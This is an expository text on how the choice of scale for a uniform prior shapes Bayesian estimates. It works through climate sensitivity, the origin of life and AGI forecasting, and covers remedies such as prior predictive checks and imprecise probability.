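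### Climate sensitivity and its reciprocal

Climate sensitivity, *S*, is the eventual rise in the Earth's average temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. The doubling traps extra heat, *F*, of about 4 watts per square metre. As the planet warms, it sends more heat back to space, and the feedback parameter, *k*, is the extra heat it loses for each degree of warming. (Climate scientists usually write the feedback parameter as λ and give it a minus sign.) After warming by *T* degrees, the planet is gaining heat at a rate of *F* − *kT*. Warming stops when this reaches zero, so

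$$S=\frac{F}{k}$$

The sensitivity *S* is 2°C if *k* is 2, 4°C if *k* is 1, and 8°C if *k* is 0.5. The closer *k* is to zero, the more a small change in *k* changes *S*. A prior that is uniform over *k* has, by the change-of-variables formula, a density over *S* proportional to 1/*S*², which gives little weight to high sensitivities. Suppose we knew only that *S* was between 1 and 10°C. The chance that it is above 6°C would be 44% with a uniform prior over *S*, but 7% with a uniform prior over *k*.

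Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, examined how the choice of scale for a uniform prior affects estimates of climate sensitivity based on observations. Their upper bound on sensitivity was much higher with a uniform prior over sensitivity than with one over feedback, according to Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*. Frame and colleagues argued that someone ignorant about sensitivity should have a uniform prior over it, as Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) note in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. Lewis rejects this argument, but says that it was influential and that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relied on it in its fourth assessment report.

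Sherwood and colleagues used knowledge of the physical processes involved to estimate the feedback parameter, *k*, at 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.44. With a prior that is uniform over *k*, this evidence alone gives a 90% range for *S* of 2.0 to 6.9°C, but with a prior that is uniform over *S* up to 20°C, the range is 2.3 to 15.7°C.

The top of the second range depends heavily on the prior's upper limit, and falls from 15.7 to 8.7°C if that limit is 10°C instead of 20°C. All very high sensitivities correspond to values of *k* close to zero, which are hard to distinguish using this evidence. As *S* increases, the probability of the evidence levels off at about 1% of its maximum. A uniform prior over *S* gives the stretch from 19 to 20°C as much weight as the stretch from 2 to 3°C, so these small probabilities add up. Without an upper limit, both the prior and the posterior would be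 improper.

The climate scientist James Annan, an early critic, agreed in a 2006 blog post, *comment on frame et al*, that natural-looking descriptions of ignorance can lead to quite different conclusions when the evidence is weak. But he did not think that this made a uniform prior over sensitivity a good choice. Curry (2011), in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, quotes the abstract of a later paper in which Annan and Julia Hargreaves call the properties of that prior "unacceptable". Most of the recent estimates had given sensitivities above 6°C a probability of more than 5%. With assumptions they considered more reasonable, Annan and Hargreaves put the upper 95% limit close to 4°C. One reason to object to the prior is that, if it is uniform up to 20°C, it gives a 70% chance that the sensitivity is above 6°C before any evidence is considered.

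### Several lines of evidence

Sherwood and colleagues, who included Annan and Hargreaves, combined evidence from the physical processes behind each feedback, the warming since the industrial revolution, and past climates, mainly the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago. They ran the calculation with both priors, and also without the evidence about physical processes. The table gives the 90% ranges. The first row is from the calculation above, and the other two are from Sherwood and colleagues.

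| Evidence | Uniform over feedback | Uniform over sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Physical processes only | 2.0 to 6.9°C | 2.3 to 15.7°C |
| Recent warming and past climates | 2.0 to 5.2°C | 2.3 to 6.9°C |
| All three | 2.3 to 4.7°C | 2.4 to 5.7°C |

The gap between the two upper limits shrinks from almost 9°C to 1.7°C and then to 1.0°C. With all the evidence, the medians are 3.1 and 3.5°C. A very high sensitivity has to fit every kind of evidence at once, and the evidence from the ice age is particularly hard to fit. A sensitivity of 6°C would require the ice age to have been about 7°C colder than pre-industrial times, which is at the extreme end of the estimates, and the ice sheets to have had less than half the effect that most studies find.

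This only works if the errors in different kinds of evidence are independent. If we measure the temperature of some water with two thermometers of different designs, each with a typical error of 2°C, their average has a typical error of 1.4°C. Reading the same thermometer twice doesn't reduce the error. Henriksson, Arjas and colleagues (2010) had criticised an earlier estimate by Annan and Hargreaves for assuming that the evidence was independent, in *Comment on "Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity"*. Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that could affect more than one kind of evidence. The most serious they found concerned which parts of the ocean warm fastest. Allowing for it widened the range based on physical processes and recent warming from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C, a fairly small change.

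Sherwood and colleagues used the prior over feedback for their main result, for a physical reason. The feedback parameter is the sum of six feedbacks, from clouds, ice, water vapour and so on. If each has its own very wide uniform prior, the prior over their sum is almost flat in the range that matters. To get a uniform prior over sensitivity, they had to assume that the feedbacks tend to cancel out. In their version, each feedback had a correlation of −0.83 with the sum of the other five. Learning about ice would then make us more confident about clouds, although nobody has evidence for such a link.

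The IPCC's sixth assessment report (2021) used much of the same evidence but did not combine it into one distribution. It gave its upper bound only medium confidence, because not every line of evidence supported the same one. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, think that future assessments should ask many experts for their priors and combine them openly. They show that two experts with broad but different priors almost agree after seeing the evidence. A third, who starts out nearly certain that *k* is about 3 (a sensitivity of 1.3°C), hardly moves, because the current evidence is not strong enough to overcome such a narrow prior.

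Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, also show that the choice of prior is no longer the only large source of disagreement. With the same uniform prior over feedback, one set of estimates for the last ice age gives a sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.7°C, and another gives 2.6 to 4.7°C. They warn that combining two lines of evidence that barely overlap will produce a deceptively narrow range, and that the more likely explanation for the small overlap may be that scientists have misinterpreted one of them. Recent estimates differ for similar reasons. According to the essay *Climate Sensitivity*, Hansen and colleagues got 4.8 ± 1.2°C, mostly from the end of the last ice age. Cooper and colleagues used the same period but corrected for the geographical pattern of temperature change, and got 2.1 to 4.1°C.

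### How readily life begins

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many scientists have taken this as a sign that life begins easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011) tested this argument in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. In their simple model, life begins on a planet like the young Earth at a constant hazard rate, *λ*.

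The model has to allow for the fact that we are here to ask the question. Intelligent life took billions of years to evolve, so we could not have found ourselves on a planet of the Earth's age where life began only recently. Suppose that life had to begin within *b* billion years for us to exist by now, and that it actually began within *a* billion years. The probability of such an early start, given that life began in time for us, is

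$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda a}}{1-e^{-\lambda b}}$$

If the rate is very high, this is close to 1. If the rate is very low, life probably began only once and was equally likely to do so at any time in the *b* billion years, so the formula gives *a*/*b*. An early start therefore favours very high rates over very low ones by a factor of *b*/*a*. In Spiegel and Turner's "optimistic" case, *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 3, so the factor is 15. In their "conservative" cases, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.9, so the factor is only 1.1. A factor of 300 would require life to have begun within 10 million years, and there is no direct evidence that it did.

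They then tried three priors, all of which allowed rates of up to 1,000 per billion years. One was uniform over the rate, one over its logarithm and one over its inverse, which is the average wait for life to begin. The last two also had a minimum rate of 0.001 per billion years. The table shows the chance, calculated from their formula for the optimistic case, that the average wait is more than a billion years.

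| Uniform over | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| the rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| the logarithm of the rate | 50% | 9% |
| the average wait | 99.9% | 99.4% |

(Spiegel and Turner give the middle figure as about 12%.) Someone with the first prior is nearly certain that life begins quickly, and someone with the third is nearly certain that it doesn't. Both were just as sure before they knew anything about the Earth's history. Both scales are reasonable choices. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer, 2008) describes the problem in terms of the average wait. In 2002, Lineweaver and Davis concluded that life is probably common on planets like the Earth, using a method that amounts to a uniform prior over the chance of life beginning within a billion years. For low rates, that is almost the same as a uniform prior over the rate, and Spiegel and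 Turner thought that this prior, more than the evidence, had produced the conclusion.

Spiegel and Turner preferred the logarithm because it does not assume that we know even the order of magnitude of the rate. But then the result depends on the minimum rate. Lowering the minimum to 10⁻¹¹ per billion years, or roughly one origin of life in our galaxy, raises the 9% to 24%. Lowering it to 10⁻²², or roughly one in the observable universe, raises the figure to 38%.

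### Kipping's objective prior

The astronomer David Kipping wanted a prior that did not need such arbitrary limits. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, imagines running the Earth's history again many times and asks in what fraction of the runs life would begin. He took the planet to be habitable for 5.3 billion years in total, so this fraction is

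$$f=1-e^{-5.3\lambda}$$

Each run is a success or a failure, like one toss of the bent coin, so Kipping gave *f* the coin's Jeffreys prior. This prior needs no minimum or maximum rate, and it makes *f* as likely to be above 1/2 as below.

But Kipping's prior, which is even-handed about *f*, makes very low rates very unlikely. It gives a probability of 0.06% to life beginning in fewer than one run in a million, while a log-uniform prior over the rate with Spiegel and Turner's lowest minimum gives 61%. Someone who suspects that life needs an extraordinary chemical accident has no reason to accept the first figure just because the prior is symmetric.

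Kipping's more persuasive result does not use a prior over the rate at all. He treated the time that intelligence takes to evolve as a second unknown, then compared the probability of the evidence if life begins very quickly with its probability if life begins very slowly. Let *T* be the 5.3 billion years and *t* the time by which life had left its first trace. If life and intelligence are both slow, every pair of waiting times that fits into *T* is about equally probable. These pairs fill a triangle with an area of *T*²/2, and those that match the Earth's record fill a square with an area of *t*². The probability of the evidence is therefore 2*t*²/*T*². If life begins almost at once, only the wait for intelligence is uncertain, and the probability is *t*/*T*. Dividing the second by the first gives

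$$\frac{T}{2t}$$

The oldest undisputed microfossils give a *t* of 0.939 billion years and a ratio of 2.8. Disputed traces of carbon from 4.1 billion years ago give a *t* of 0.304 billion years and a ratio of 8.7. Both ratios are minimum values, because the ratio increases if intelligence evolves faster. When Kipping averaged over the unknown rate for intelligence, a Jeffreys prior and a uniform prior over the corresponding fraction gave almost the same answer (9.5 and 9.6 with the earlier date). He also found weak support, at odds of about 3 to 2, for intelligence being rare.

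*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. This earlier date for the first life raises the ratio to 13, above the usual threshold of 10 for strong evidence. The ratio stays at 10 or more even if an unknown civilisation arose half a billion years ago. Kipping warns that the new date may be wrong and that conditions like the Earth's could be rare.

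A ratio of 13 means odds of 13 to 1 only for someone who started with even odds. Someone who started with odds of a million to one against life beginning quickly would still have odds of about 77,000 to one against it. Whatever the prior, life's early start favours high rates over very low ones but cannot rule out the very low ones, and intelligence does not usually evolve in much less than a billion years.

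### Why the evidence overcame the prior in only one case

In both disputes, the prior matters most where the evidence barely separates one value from another. A single estimate of feedback fits all very high sensitivities about equally badly, and life's early start fits all very low rates about equally badly. Climate scientists could reduce the problem by finding other evidence with separate errors, because each new line of evidence further lowers the probability of values that fit poorly. Older fossils do not help in this way, because they can give a better date for the origin of life on Earth but are still evidence of the same origin, which had to happen for us to be here.

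A second, independent origin would be much stronger evidence, because our existence doesn't require one. Spiegel and Turner considered the case in which life also began on Mars within 500 million years of the planet becoming habitable. At very low rates, the probability of this is proportional to the rate, so it approaches zero instead of levelling off. The chance of an average wait of more than a billion years would then fall from 9% to 1% under the log-uniform prior, and lowering the minimum rate would hardly change that. Under the prior uniform over the average wait, it would fall from 99.4% to 45%.

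Forecasting a one-off technology resembles the origin-of-life dispute more than the climate-sensitivity dispute, and forecasters have even less evidence because the event has not happened yet. They can measure compute and benchmark scores quite precisely, but they have no independent measurements of the levels AGI requires.

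## Whether choosing a scale brings in empirical knowledge

Sherwood and colleagues chose a prior uniform over feedback because of how the climate works, and Aschenbrenner chose orders of magnitude because of how AI models improve. Yet people often call a uniform prior neutral or uninformative, as if it contained no opinion about the world. Critics think this label is wrong, and we can set out their charge in five steps:

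1. A uniform prior needs a scale.
2. Logic alone does not select one.
3. Different scales give materially different probabilities.
4. So a reasoned choice of scale rests on beliefs about how the quantity arises.
5. So the prior is informative.

The first step follows from the change-of-variables formula. The third is true when the range is wide and the evidence is weak, as in most AI forecasts, but not when data have narrowed the range. The second, fourth and fifth steps remain to be assessed.

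### Fisher, Seidenfeld and the "empirical rabbit"

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, attacked the custom of giving an unknown chance of success, *p*, a uniform prior. He complained that it produced a vital piece of knowledge, the exact distribution of *p*, "out of an assumption of complete ignorance". We could just as well measure the chance by an angle *θ*, where

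$$\sin\theta = 2p-1$$

After ten failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/12 (8.3%) if the prior was uniform in *p*, and 0.5/11 (4.5%) if it was uniform in *θ*. Fisher thought *θ* was more suitable for some purposes. Jeffreys's rule, published 24 years later, gives a prior that is uniform in *θ*.

Fisher made the same complaint about lists of hypotheses. Suppose a rash comes from either an allergy or an infection, and we give each a probability of 1/2. If we instead count infections caught on weekdays and at weekends as separate hypotheses, and give all three hypotheses equal probability, the odds on infection double. The day obviously shouldn't matter, but Fisher knew of no criterion for separating irrelevant distinctions like this from relevant ones.

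The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld made a similar criticism of objective Bayesians, who think that a body of evidence determines a single correct prior. In *Why I Am Not an Objective Bayesian* (1979), he argued that their rules for representing ignorance conflict with Bayes' rule. For example, if we apply Jeffreys's rule to whichever measurement of a cube comes first, the prior is uniform over the side if we measure the side first, but uniform over the volume if we weigh the cube first. The same two readings then lead to different conclusions depending on their order. Seidenfeld also argued that the maximum entropy principle can produce a distribution with more empirical content than the state of belief it is meant to represent.

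A commenter on an online forum, citing Seidenfeld, called the choice of scale "an empirical rabbit" that Jaynes and others were trying to pull "out of an a priori hat". (Something is a priori if we can know it without evidence.) North (2010), in *An Empirical Approach to Symmetry and Probability*, takes a similar view of successful symmetry arguments. We rightly infer that a fair coin is equally likely to land on either side, but she thinks our success has an empirical explanation. In her view, a priori symmetries need never constrain even our initial probabilities.

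Some early uses of the principle have the same ambiguity. In the 1730s Daniel Bernoulli argued that the planets' orbits could not have lined up with the sun's equator by chance. None of the six known orbits was tilted by more than 7.5°, a twelfth of the possible 90°, so he put the probability at 1/12⁶, or about 3 in 10 million. Van Fraassen asks in *Indifference* whether such a number follows from knowing nothing about the physical situation, or from assuming that nothing physical favoured one angle over another. The second is a claim about nature, and it still leaves a choice of scale. If an orbit's axis is equally likely to point in any direction, small tilts are less likely, and the probability falls to about 4 in 10 trillion. Bernoulli's conclusion holds on both scales only because both probabilities are tiny.

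### How much a change of units can settle

The best reply to the second step is that logic does determine a scale for some quantities. In 1968 Jaynes imagined two observers whose watches run at different rates. If neither knows anything about how fast a process is, they should have the same prior for its rate. This requirement again leads to the log-uniform density.

Norton objects that the two observers are not in the same state of knowledge. If one measures in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that one of them will get a number 60 times as large as the other's. Jaynes assumes this difference doesn't matter, which is plausible but doesn't follow from logic alone.

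This gap seems small, but there are larger ones. Jaynes pointed out that knowing a quantity is positive is not enough to justify the log-uniform density, because a change of scale can turn a quantity that takes any real value into a positive one. We must also know that the quantity's unit is arbitrary.

The argument from units can give two answers to one question. The unit in which we count compute is arbitrary, so the compute that AGI requires should have a log-uniform prior. The number of orders of magnitude remaining then has a uniform prior. But we could count what remains in doublings instead of factors of ten, so that unit is arbitrary too, and by the same argument the number remaining should have a log-uniform prior. If between 1 and 12 orders of magnitude remain, the chance that at most 5 remain is 36% under the uniform prior and 65% under the log-uniform one.

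The argument also assumes that we have no idea of the quantity's size. Jaynes wrote that if a change of scale makes a problem look different to us, we were not completely ignorant. He accepted that this is true of every real problem, since nobody would treat a question about something the size of an atom like one about something the size of the galaxy. Forecasters know that 10¹² FLOP is not enough to train an AGI, and few would take a requirement of 10⁸⁰ FLOP seriously. For them, the unit is irrelevant only within limits set by what they know about past training runs and biology.

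The results depend heavily on those limits. Without them, the log-uniform density can't give the chance of AGI by any date. In the earlier illustration with 12 orders of magnitude, doubling the upper limit changed the result almost as much as changing the scale did.

Jaynes concluded that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a prior until we specify which changes leave the problem the same. Drory showed with chords that which changes those are depends on the procedure we have in mind. Philosophers' attempts to find a privileged description also needed facts about causes, or gave no answer. The second step therefore looks sound for the quantities AI forecasters care about.

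### Beliefs behind the scales used for AI

If we give AGI the same chance of arriving in each year, we assume that whatever brings it closer happens at a steady pace. This is hard to believe if the pace depends on compute. At METR's rate of 2.6-fold growth a year, developers would use about 46 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026. A flat prior over years suits someone who thinks AGI depends on a discovery that more money and hardware can't speed up.

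Giving each order of magnitude of compute the same chance of bringing AGI assumes that equal *proportional* increases matter equally. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's compute to its error at predicting text. In their usual form, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error above some floor by the same percentage, so the absolute reductions get smaller. This is compatible with a uniform prior over orders of magnitude and with a uniform prior over error. Suppose each order lowers this error by 11%, and AGI appears once the error has fallen to some unknown level within the next 12 orders. The first five orders then have a 42% chance of bringing AGI if every order is equally likely to bring it, but a 59% chance if every equal reduction in error is equally likely to, because the early orders lower the error most.

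A prior over doubling times assumes that the trend is exponential, with a single doubling time. METR estimates a much shorter doubling time for recent years than for the whole period, which suggests that no single value describes the trend. Switching to growth rates doesn't remove this assumption, because both scales describe the same family of curves. Comparing the two scales can therefore show where their results differ, but it can't reveal an error in an assumption they share.

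Laplace's rule of succession depends on a less obvious belief. Suppose a chemist finds a jar of an unknown compound, and one sample dissolves in water. We would be almost sure that the next sample will dissolve too, but Laplace's rule gives this a probability of only 2/3. Jaynes derived a different prior for complete ignorance about a chance, with a density proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

Updating this prior on one success and one failure gives the uniform prior. He concluded that a uniform prior suits someone who already knows that both success and failure are physically possible. Applied to AGI, his prior for complete ignorance would still put overwhelming weight on values of *p* near zero, however many years passed without success. So a forecaster who gets a date from Laplace's rule is not completely ignorant, but has assumed, reasonably, that AGI is possible. Davidson's first-trial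 probability adds beliefs about how long difficult research takes.

### Evidence that a prior imitates

The fifth step depends on what "informative" means. A prior might be informative because someone derived it from evidence, or because it has the same effect as evidence.

The cubes illustrate the second sense. Suppose we start with a uniform prior over the side *s*, from 0 to 2 cm, and then learn that the next cube is the largest of three that the factory made independently. Bayes' rule changes our density to 3*s*²/8, the same density that a uniform prior over volume gives without this evidence. Someone who starts with a uniform prior over volume is therefore as confident that the cube is large as someone who started with a uniform prior over side and then learned this. The person who starts from volume can object in turn that a uniform prior over side is like having evidence that the cube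 is small.

Each prior is informative by the standard of the other, and we have no neutral prior to judge them both by. A scale chosen out of habit gives the same odds as the same scale chosen for a reason, but we then have no reason to trust those odds. So the conclusion is right in the second sense for every uniform prior, but in the first sense only when someone chose the scale for a good reason.

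### When using knowledge is a strength

None of this shows that a forecaster should avoid empirical knowledge. Fisher accepted priors that came from real knowledge. According to *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference* (2022), he objected to the uniform prior as a description of ignorance, but had only praise for the eighteenth-century paper in which Thomas Bayes first used a uniform prior.

In Bayes's example, someone throws a ball onto a table and marks where it stops. They then throw more balls and report only how many stop to the left of the mark. The chance *p* that a ball stops to the left is uniform between 0 and 1, because Bayes specified that the first ball was equally likely to stop anywhere along the table. In 1920 the statistician Karl Pearson noticed that *p* is uniform even if the balls tend to collect at one end. This is true only because the same process places the mark and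 the later balls, so that the first ball is equally likely to have any rank from left to right. Pearson at first thought his result justified Laplace's rule for all unknown chances, but he eventually saw the difference and credited Ethel Newbold with explaining it to him. The uniform prior is right in Bayes's example because we know how *p* came about, and we have no such knowledge about the yearly chance of inventing AGI.

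Kadane (2006) goes further and regards the need for knowledge as an advantage. He defends personal Bayesianism, in which a prior represents one person's opinion. He points out that the rules for objective priors, including Jeffreys priors, reference priors and maximum entropy, contradict each other. He thinks that having to defend a personal prior encourages better science because the statistician must study the subject in depth. On this view, a statistician who chose orders of magnitude because of scaling laws would be wrong only to call the resulting prior uninformative. Norton suggests that no prior should be called anything stronger than a "partial ignorance prior".

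This defence seems right, but knowledge that supports a scale may not support a flat distribution on it. A forecaster who chooses orders of magnitude because of scaling laws still relies on indifference when she makes the distribution flat.

### Unnoticed assumptions and double counting

Readers can dispute forecasters' reasons for choosing a scale when the forecasters explain them, as Aschenbrenner and Davidson did. If nobody notices the choice, a model can contain claims that its makers reject. A mistake of scale in the *AI 2027* model, for example, implied that early AI had slowed research down.

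A forecaster can also go wrong by using the same knowledge twice. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that AGI needs at most five more orders of magnitude of compute. She then learns that benchmark scores have risen quickly with each recent order, which she thinks is four times as probable if at most five orders remain as if more do. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the chance becomes 50%. But suppose she had already used these scores to choose a scale on which the chance was 50%. If she then updates on them, she gets 80%, which is too high because Bayes' rule requires a prior that doesn't already include the evidence.

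Using the same body of knowledge to choose the scale and to update isn't always double counting. Sherwood and colleagues based their prior on the fact that the climate's feedback parameter is a sum of six feedbacks, which is true whatever their sizes. They saved the evidence about the sizes for the update. Similarly, a forecaster might choose orders of magnitude as her scale because scores have risen steadily with each order, and then update on how fast they have risen. This is legitimate if she would have chosen the same scale had the rise been slower but equally steady.

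The two uses are harder to keep apart in a large model that its makers revise every few months. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time, partly because of METR's new trend. In November Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched a speed-up they had inferred from another METR estimate. The two measurements are different, but a real speed-up in AI research would affect both. If that speed-up had already influenced the inputs to the simulations, selecting the histories that matched it counted part of it twice and made the forecast dates too early.

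## What a forecaster can do when no scale is privileged

A forecaster who has no good reason to prefer one scale can run her model on several scales, average the results, test each prior by what it predicts, or give up on a single distribution. Each method has drawbacks, and all of them require judgement. If she asks other people for their estimates instead, the wording of her question can influence which scale they use.

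### Running the model on several scales

The simplest method is to run the model once for each plausible scale and report every result. In Davidson and Houlden's takeoff model, priors uniform over the returns to research *r*, the logarithm of *r* and 1/*r* give an 81%, 58% and 33% chance of acceleration. Reporting the full range shows readers that the bounds on *r* do not determine how likely acceleration is, which they could not tell from the 58% figure alone.

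Rerunning the model also shows when the scale doesn't matter. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, by Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, gives the example of 75 trials with an unknown chance of success. If 40 succeed, a uniform prior and Jeffreys's prior both put the chance of another success at 53%. If all 75 succeed, the uniform prior gives a 1.3% chance that the next trial fails, twice the figure from Jeffreys's prior. Decades of research without AGI are also an unbroken run of one outcome, so rerunning the model matters more for forecasts based on them than for most.

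The reported range depends on which scales the forecaster tries. If she adds priors uniform over *r*² and 1/*r*², the range for the takeoff model widens to between 15% and 93%, and higher powers would widen it to nearly 0 to 100%. So she needs a reason to include each scale, such as that it appears in the model's equations. The number of runs also grows quickly, since three scales for each of the model's four inputs make 81 combinations. Changing the scale for one input at a time takes fewer runs and usually shows which input deserves more research, but it can miss effects that appear only when two scales change together.

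### Mixing the scales

A range doesn't show how probable the values inside it are. To get one number, the forecaster can give each prior a weight and average the results. With equal weights, the chance of acceleration is 57%.

The mixture is an ordinary prior, so we can update it with Bayes' rule. If we learn that *r* is above 1, the weight on the prior uniform over *r* rises from 33% to 47%, because that prior gave this result the highest probability, and the weight on the prior uniform over 1/*r* falls to 19%. The chance that *r* is above 2 rises from 29% to 50%.

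But the forecaster now has to choose the weights, and if she weights the scales equally, the average depends on which scales she lists. The same was true when Davidson averaged his models of research. Ord's version of *r* is a linear function of 1/*r*, so a uniform prior on either one gives the same distribution. If she lists Ord's version as a fourth scale, she counts that distribution twice and the average falls to 51%.

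Averaging can require a choice of scale, too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares two ways to combine the opinions of two experts. If one gives an event a probability of 10% and the other gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the second expert's figure drops to 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the experts' odds (the square root of their product) gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. For the chance of an initial speed-up of at least 20-fold in the takeoff model, which was 4%, 17% or 40% depending on the scale, the two methods give 20% and 15%. The ordinary average is right for someone unsure which of the three priors to adopt, because it follows from the rules of probability.

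Averaging dates works much worse. When a survey asked AI researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every job, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. Adamczewski preferred the median, partly because it gives the same combined forecast whether we take it over years or over probabilities.

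### Checking what a prior predicts

A forecaster can also reject some priors before she averages anything. In a prior predictive check, she runs a Monte Carlo simulation of the data or events her priors imply and looks at the results before using any real data. If many of the results would seem absurd to a knowledgeable person, she changes her priors.

Gelman and colleagues show the need for background knowledge in choosing a prior with a study of about 3,000 people, which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a uniform prior over the difference, the probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls is 99.2%. But the proportion of girls among births is stable at about 48.5%, and it differs by only about half a point between groups such as black and white Americans. A bell-shaped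 prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point reduces the best estimate from 8 points to 0.2 and the probability from 99.2% to about 64%.

A predictive check reveals the problem. A prior uniform over all possible differences gives roughly an 80% chance that the two groups of parents differ by more than 10 percentage points in their probability of having a girl, which nobody who knows the birth statistics would believe. Trying other scales would not have revealed this. A uniform prior over the log-odds of having a girl gives almost the same answer, because the probabilities involved are far from 0 and 1.

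A vague prior over a model's inputs can imply a strong belief about its output. Seaman, Seaman and Stamey (2012), in *Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors*, say users do not always recognise this danger. Suppose a modeller knows nothing about how often an AI system will succeed at some task, and expresses this with a wide bell curve over the log-odds of success, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. This prior gives a 65% chance that the system's success rate is below 1% or above 99%. *A discussion on Bayesian analysis* (2014), a response to Seaman and colleagues, points out that conclusions sometimes stay stable under different vague priors. This is less reassuring when there are few data.

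We can apply the check to the unknown trend whose doubling time was between 2 and 12 months. The table shows the probability each prior assigns to a rise of at least 32-fold in a year, which requires a doubling time of 73 days or less.

| Uniform over | Chance of at least a 32-fold rise in a year |
|---|---|
| doubling time | 4% |
| logarithm of the doubling time | 10% |
| growth rate | 20% |
| yearly multiple | 52% |

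Even METR's fastest trend for time horizons, a doubling every 89 days, is slower than this. A forecaster who can't believe that such a pace is more likely than not has a reason to drop the last prior. She may find the other three figures acceptable, in which case the check gives her no reason to prefer one of those priors. If she used METR's trends to drop a prior, updating on them later would count the same evidence twice.

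The check is least useful for the date of AGI itself, because a forecaster who changes her inputs until the date looks right has only recovered the opinion she started with. She can learn more by checking quantities she knows better, including past ones. Davidson did this when he rejected Laplace's rule for implying a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of the Dartmouth workshop. She should also simulate all the inputs together, because, as Gelman and colleagues warn, priors that look reasonable one at a time can jointly imply something strange.

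### A set of distributions instead of one

Some philosophers think that anyone who adopts a single distribution assumes more than an ignorant person knows. Their approach, called imprecise probability, represents a state of belief by a set of distributions, or representor. They update each distribution separately by Bayes' rule and give the probability of an event as the range from the lowest value in the set to the highest. If the set contains our three priors over *r*, the chance of acceleration is 33% to 81%. We got the same two numbers when we reran the model, but we used them there to test how much a forecast depended on the scale, whereas imprecise probability treats the range as the forecast.

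Using a range of probabilities avoids choosing either a scale or weights, but it makes decisions harder. Suppose a forecaster can buy a bet that pays £10 if progress accelerates. Her range doesn't settle whether £5 is a good price. If she cautiously values each bet by its lowest expected payout across the range, she will pay up to £3.30 for this bet and up to £1.90 for one that pays £10 if progress doesn't accelerate. She will therefore turn down both at £4 each, although buying the pair would give her a certain profit of £2.

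The most extreme version is the wide interval view, on which someone with no evidence about the chances should include every probability from 0 to 1 in their range. Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, argues against it with two urns. The balls in one can be black or white, and those in the other can be any of ten colours, including black. We know nothing about the proportions in either. If drawing a black ball wins us a million dollars, it seems clear that we should draw from the first urn. But the wide interval view gives black the same range in both urns, so it gives us no reason to prefer either. Wilcox defends indifference only where there is one correct way to divide up a finite number of outcomes, so the argument doesn't help with cubes or doubling times.

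A forecaster who starts with every possible prior also can't learn from the evidence. Suppose we represent our ignorance about the yearly chance of AGI by the set of all priors over it. For any number between 0 and 1, the set includes priors confined to a narrow band around that number, and they stay in that band however many years pass without AGI. After 64 such years, the set's probabilities of AGI next year still range from 0 to 1.

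To learn anything, we have to exclude the priors that data change least. Suppose we keep the two imaginary trials in Laplace's rule but allow any split between success and failure. After 64 failures, the chance of success next year is between 0 and 3%, and the chance within 16 years is between 0 and 36%. With four imaginary trials, the chance within 16 years could be as high as 58%. Limiting the number of imaginary trials therefore makes learning possible, but we also have to choose that limit.

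### White's coin

Roger White, who defended the principle of indifference against the cube factory example, has an argument that also counts against less extreme sets of probabilities. *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) presents it as a case for the old-fashioned answer that a claim we know nothing about has a probability of 1/2.

Suppose we have no idea whether some claim is true, but a friend knows. She takes a fair coin, paints over both faces, and writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. We now know that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so our probabilities for heads and for the claim must be the same. Before the toss, our probability for heads was 1/2, while our probability for the claim was anything from 0 to 1.

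We can apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set. If a distribution gives the claim a probability of *x*, then

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{claim up})=\frac{\tfrac12x}{\tfrac12x+\tfrac12(1-x)}=x$$

The probability of heads therefore spreads from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, an effect called dilation. If the denial had landed facing up, the probability would have been 1 − *x*, which covers the same range. So we know before the toss that we will stop being 50% confident in heads, whichever side we see. White finds this absurd and thinks the claim should have had a probability of 1/2 all along.

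Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that the standard theory of imprecise probability, as James Joyce defends it, leads to inconsistent beliefs here when combined with van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Roughly, that principle requires our present beliefs to match the beliefs we expect to have later. Topey concludes that supporters of imprecise probability need a compelling reason to reject the principle, or must accept precise probabilities in White's case.

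Lingamneni (2014), in *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle*, replies that the puzzle supports suspending judgement if we think about frequencies. Over many tosses with the same claim, those that land with the claim facing up are all heads if the claim is true and all tails if it is false. Someone who bet on heads each time the claim came up would therefore win every bet or lose every bet. The coin is fair, but the side we see connects it to something we know nothing about, so letting our confidence in heads dilate is less absurd than it first seems. This doesn't refute someone who gives the claim a probability of 1/2 from the start.

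### Publishing imprecise forecasts

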